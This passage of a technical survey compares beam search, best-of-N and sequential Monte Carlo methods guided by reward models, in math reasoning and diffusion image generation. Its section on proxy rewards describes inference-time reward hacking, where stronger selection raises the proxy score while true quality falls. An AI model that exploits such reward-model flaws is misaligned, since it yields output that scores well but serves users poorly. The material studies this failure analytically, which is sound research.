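The strongest opposing evidence comes from beam search. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared it with independent sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using two 7-billion-parameter models. At each step, the search generated eight candidates for every prefix it would keep, then kept the highest-scoring ones. The scores came from either a value model, trained to predict whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer, or a process reward model, trained to judge individual steps.

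They measured coverage with each method producing the same number of finished solutions. With the value model on MATH, guided search was ahead at one solution, but independent sampling overtook it at four and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. The table shows how far guided search was ahead or behind at each difficulty level for one of the two language models.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
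|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, after training on levels 1–4 only | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search fell behind even though it generated more text per finished solution, because it also wrote the candidates it discarded.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues completed partial solutions several times (16 times on MATH) and counted a partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model, the search had generated valid partial solutions at some step and then dropped all of them. This is premature commitment, although the test for validity is generous because one lucky completion is enough.

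They also tried choosing survivors at random, with probabilities from a softmax of the scores, as many SMC decoders do. On MATH, this raised the share of selection steps at which a valid prefix survived by 2.8 percentage points at a temperature of 0.1, and by 6.1 points at a temperature of 10. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 gives the best candidate at most about 1.1 times the weight of the worst. Choosing eight of 64 candidates almost at random therefore preserved a valid prefix more often than keeping the eight with the highest scores, possibly because the top candidates tend to be similar and share the same mistake. This test covered single selection steps, so it doesn't show how much coverage a whole run would gain.

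*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) gives a statistical reason why ranking fails on hard problems. If scores contain random errors, the highest score among many hopeless prefixes is likely to be a large overestimate. Suppose one viable prefix has a true score two standard deviations of the noise above all the others. A single hopeless prefix outscores it 8% of the time, at least one of seven does 29% of the time, and at least one of 63 does 62% of the time.

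A larger pool is harmful here only because it adds no viable prefixes. If eight of the 64 prefixes were viable, a hopeless one would score highest only about 7% of the time. The effect is therefore worst when the base model rarely finds a viable step, which fits the larger deficits on hard problems. A search that keeps several prefixes fails less often, because several hopeless ones must outscore every viable one, but it faces this risk at every step.

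Their remedy chooses a set of prefixes with a high total score and low similarity. It maximises

$$\sum_{i} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}},$$

where both sums run over the chosen prefixes, $s_i$ is a score, $B$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $K_{ij}$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical prefixes to near 0 for very different ones. With $B=0.5$, two near-copies that score 0.9 each are worth $1.8-0.5\times2=0.8$. Replacing one of them with a very different prefix that scores 0.7 gives $1.6-0.5\times1.41=0.89$, so the method prefers the mixed pair. It improved on ordinary guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat all the methods compared in 14 of 16 settings. This supports keeping varied prefixes when scores are unreliable. However, the method measures similarity between texts and ignores ancestry, so it can be satisfied with two very different branches of one lineage.

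The disadvantage of guided search shrinks when only one selected answer counts. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 23 benchmarks. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, and beam search with four prefixes reached 71.8% or 71.9%, depending on how it combined the scores. Even a search that kept a single lineage, choosing the best of six candidates at each step, reached 71.6%, only about one point below best-of-8. Guided search was still a poor use of computation because it generated considerably more tokens.

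At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the reward model often failed to pick an available correct solution. Its score correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Better coverage may therefore not improve the selected answer, as Ahmadi and colleagues found with Chopthin and process reward models.

These results are compatible with those of Golowich and colleagues. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, using a search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidates, while Golowich and colleagues measured the accuracy of one selected answer, using random resampling and a different reward model. Best-of-$N$ also relies on the reward model for its final choice, so errors in that model limit both SMC and best-of-$N$. Golowich and colleagues tested mathematics only at $N=32$, and the advantage of SMC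 could shrink or disappear at larger budgets. Coverage is the more relevant measure for code with tests or proofs with a checker, because a program can find the correct output among many wrong ones.

### When the reward stands in for quality

Many reward models predict human preferences, and no exact test can catch their mistakes. Stronger selection on such a proxy can raise the score while quality falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-$N$ and some related methods, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call it reward hacking when the true reward rises and then falls.

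Suppose a text's quality equals its percentile on the proxy reward, scaled from 0 to 1, up to the 95th percentile. Texts above that exploit a flaw in the reward model and have a quality of 0.

| Independent samples | Average percentile of the chosen text | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 98 | 0.04 |

Lineage loss could make this better or worse. If an early prefix benefits from the flaw and takes over the population, every output has the flaw. But collapse also leaves fewer distinct texts for the final choice. If 16 particles contained only four distinct texts, each an independent draw from the base model, choosing the highest score would give an average quality of 0.62 instead of 0.39. Keeping more lineages alive would then make the output worse, unless the final choice also favored high scores less strongly.

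Most measurements of particle methods come from image generation with diffusion models. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that SMC tends to collapse to the particle with the highest expected reward, which greatly reduces variety. In *VASR* (Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), the reward is the log-probability that a classifier gives to the requested class. At $\beta=1$, the tilted target is therefore the distribution of images of that class, and maximizing the reward overshoots it. The table shows four particle methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. FID measures the distance between the generated images and a reference set, and lower is better.

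| Method | Average reward | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDS | −0.04 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| FKD | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| VASR | −0.21 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| DAS | −0.54 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

TDS had the highest reward, the worst FID and the least variety. Shekhar and colleagues attribute its high reward to collapse, but the methods differ in more than how many particles survive, so other differences may also have contributed.

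Shekhar and colleagues ran a closer test, comparing systematic with multinomial resampling under the same weights. Systematic resampling preserved about 1.5 times as many particles at each resampling event. When they raised the tilt strength under systematic resampling from 1 to 15, the number of surviving particles fell from about 1,500 to 1,000 and FID worsened from 0.40 to 1.65. At a strength of 4, the survivor count and FID were both close to those for multinomial resampling, and they conclude that the difference in quality comes mainly from lineage diversity. However, a stronger tilt also changes the target, which would worsen FID even if no lineages disappeared. They also count survivors of only one event, so we can't tell how many of the initial particles have descendants at the end.

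In another of their results, however, the method that concentrated copies more did not over-optimise more. When the reward was a model's rating of how attractive an image is, FKD reached the highest scores, but its images were visibly distorted. A variant called VASR-MAX, which concentrates copies on the highest-scoring particle, produced images that looked more faithful to the prompts. The two methods also resampled on different schedules, and the comparison of distortion is based on looking at examples.

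Particle methods can also raise a reward without obvious damage. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduced DAS, which applies the tilt gradually. DAS matched or exceeded the target rewards of fine-tuned image models while keeping more variety and doing well on rewards it had not optimised. With few reward queries, it improved both target and unseen rewards by up to 20%. The comparison was with fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from preventing collapse.

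None of these experiments isolates the effect of particle collapse on reward over-optimisation. That would require varying only the number of surviving lineages, keeping the reward model, the tilt and the method of choosing the final output fixed, and having people judge the outputs. The comparison of resampling schemes in *VASR* comes closest, but it uses a classifier's reward and an automatic measure of image quality.

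### When the aim is variety or calibration

Collapse is itself a failure when the user wants several different drafts, or an estimate of how often a certain answer occurs under the tilted target. Suppose an early step determines whether a text answers yes or no, and 30% of the target's texts answer yes. If all 16 particles descend from one prefix at that step, the run estimates 0% or 100%. The average over many runs can still be exactly 30%, but a single run is no more informative than one sample.

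Partial collapse has the same effect to a lesser degree. Let $c$ be the probability that two particles with equal weights share the same prefix at the deciding step, and treat different prefixes as independent. The estimate is then as precise as one from

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}$$

independent texts. For 16 particles, this is 3.4 texts at $c=0.25$ and 1.9 at $c=0.5$.

One way around collapse within a run is to take a single text from each of several runs. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, steered a diffusion language model towards toxic text as a test of control and generated ten independent continuations for each of 15 prompts. The share of toxic texts was 2.2% for best-of-$N$, 25% for ordinary SMC, and 40% when the method examined several candidate next states for each particle before choosing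 one. Resampling can therefore be very effective at finding a rare kind of text, and collapse within a run doesn't make texts from separate runs alike. However, separate runs multiply the computation, and if the same early mistake occurs in every run, more runs won't restore the missing kinds of text.

### What each measure can detect

Accuracy gives a lower bound on distributional error, but not an upper bound. If $\phi$ is a test of correctness, the tilted target gives probability only to correct texts, so the total variation distance between a method's output distribution and the target is at least the method's error rate. For a method with 74% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.26. But a method that always returns the same correct proof has 100% accuracy, and its distance from the target is still close to 1 if the target spreads most of its probability over other correct proofs.

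A second reward model, kept out of the optimisation, can detect some errors in the first, but it can miss collapse. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports that during the first 30 steps of fine-tuning, a held-out reward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 on one set of prompts, while the variety of images fell from 0.30 to 0.18. The held-out model scored each image separately, so it couldn't detect that the images for a prompt had become alike. Scoring particles separately has the same limitation when they share most of their text.

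| Measure | Effect of collapse | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional error of one output per run | Rises if bad scores remove some kinds of text too often; purely random lineage loss has no effect | Whether outputs from the same run differ |
| Coverage | Falls if the surviving prefix is bad, but can rise if it is good | Whether anyone can identify the correct output, and whether the proportions are right |
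| Selected accuracy | Can rise or fall, and may barely change if the selection rule is weak | Correct solutions of other kinds that disappeared |
| Proxy reward | Often rises | Errors in the reward model |
| True reward or human rating of single outputs | Falls if the surviving prefix exploits an error in the proxy, but can otherwise rise | Sameness across outputs |
| Variety within a run | Falls | Whether the outputs are any good |
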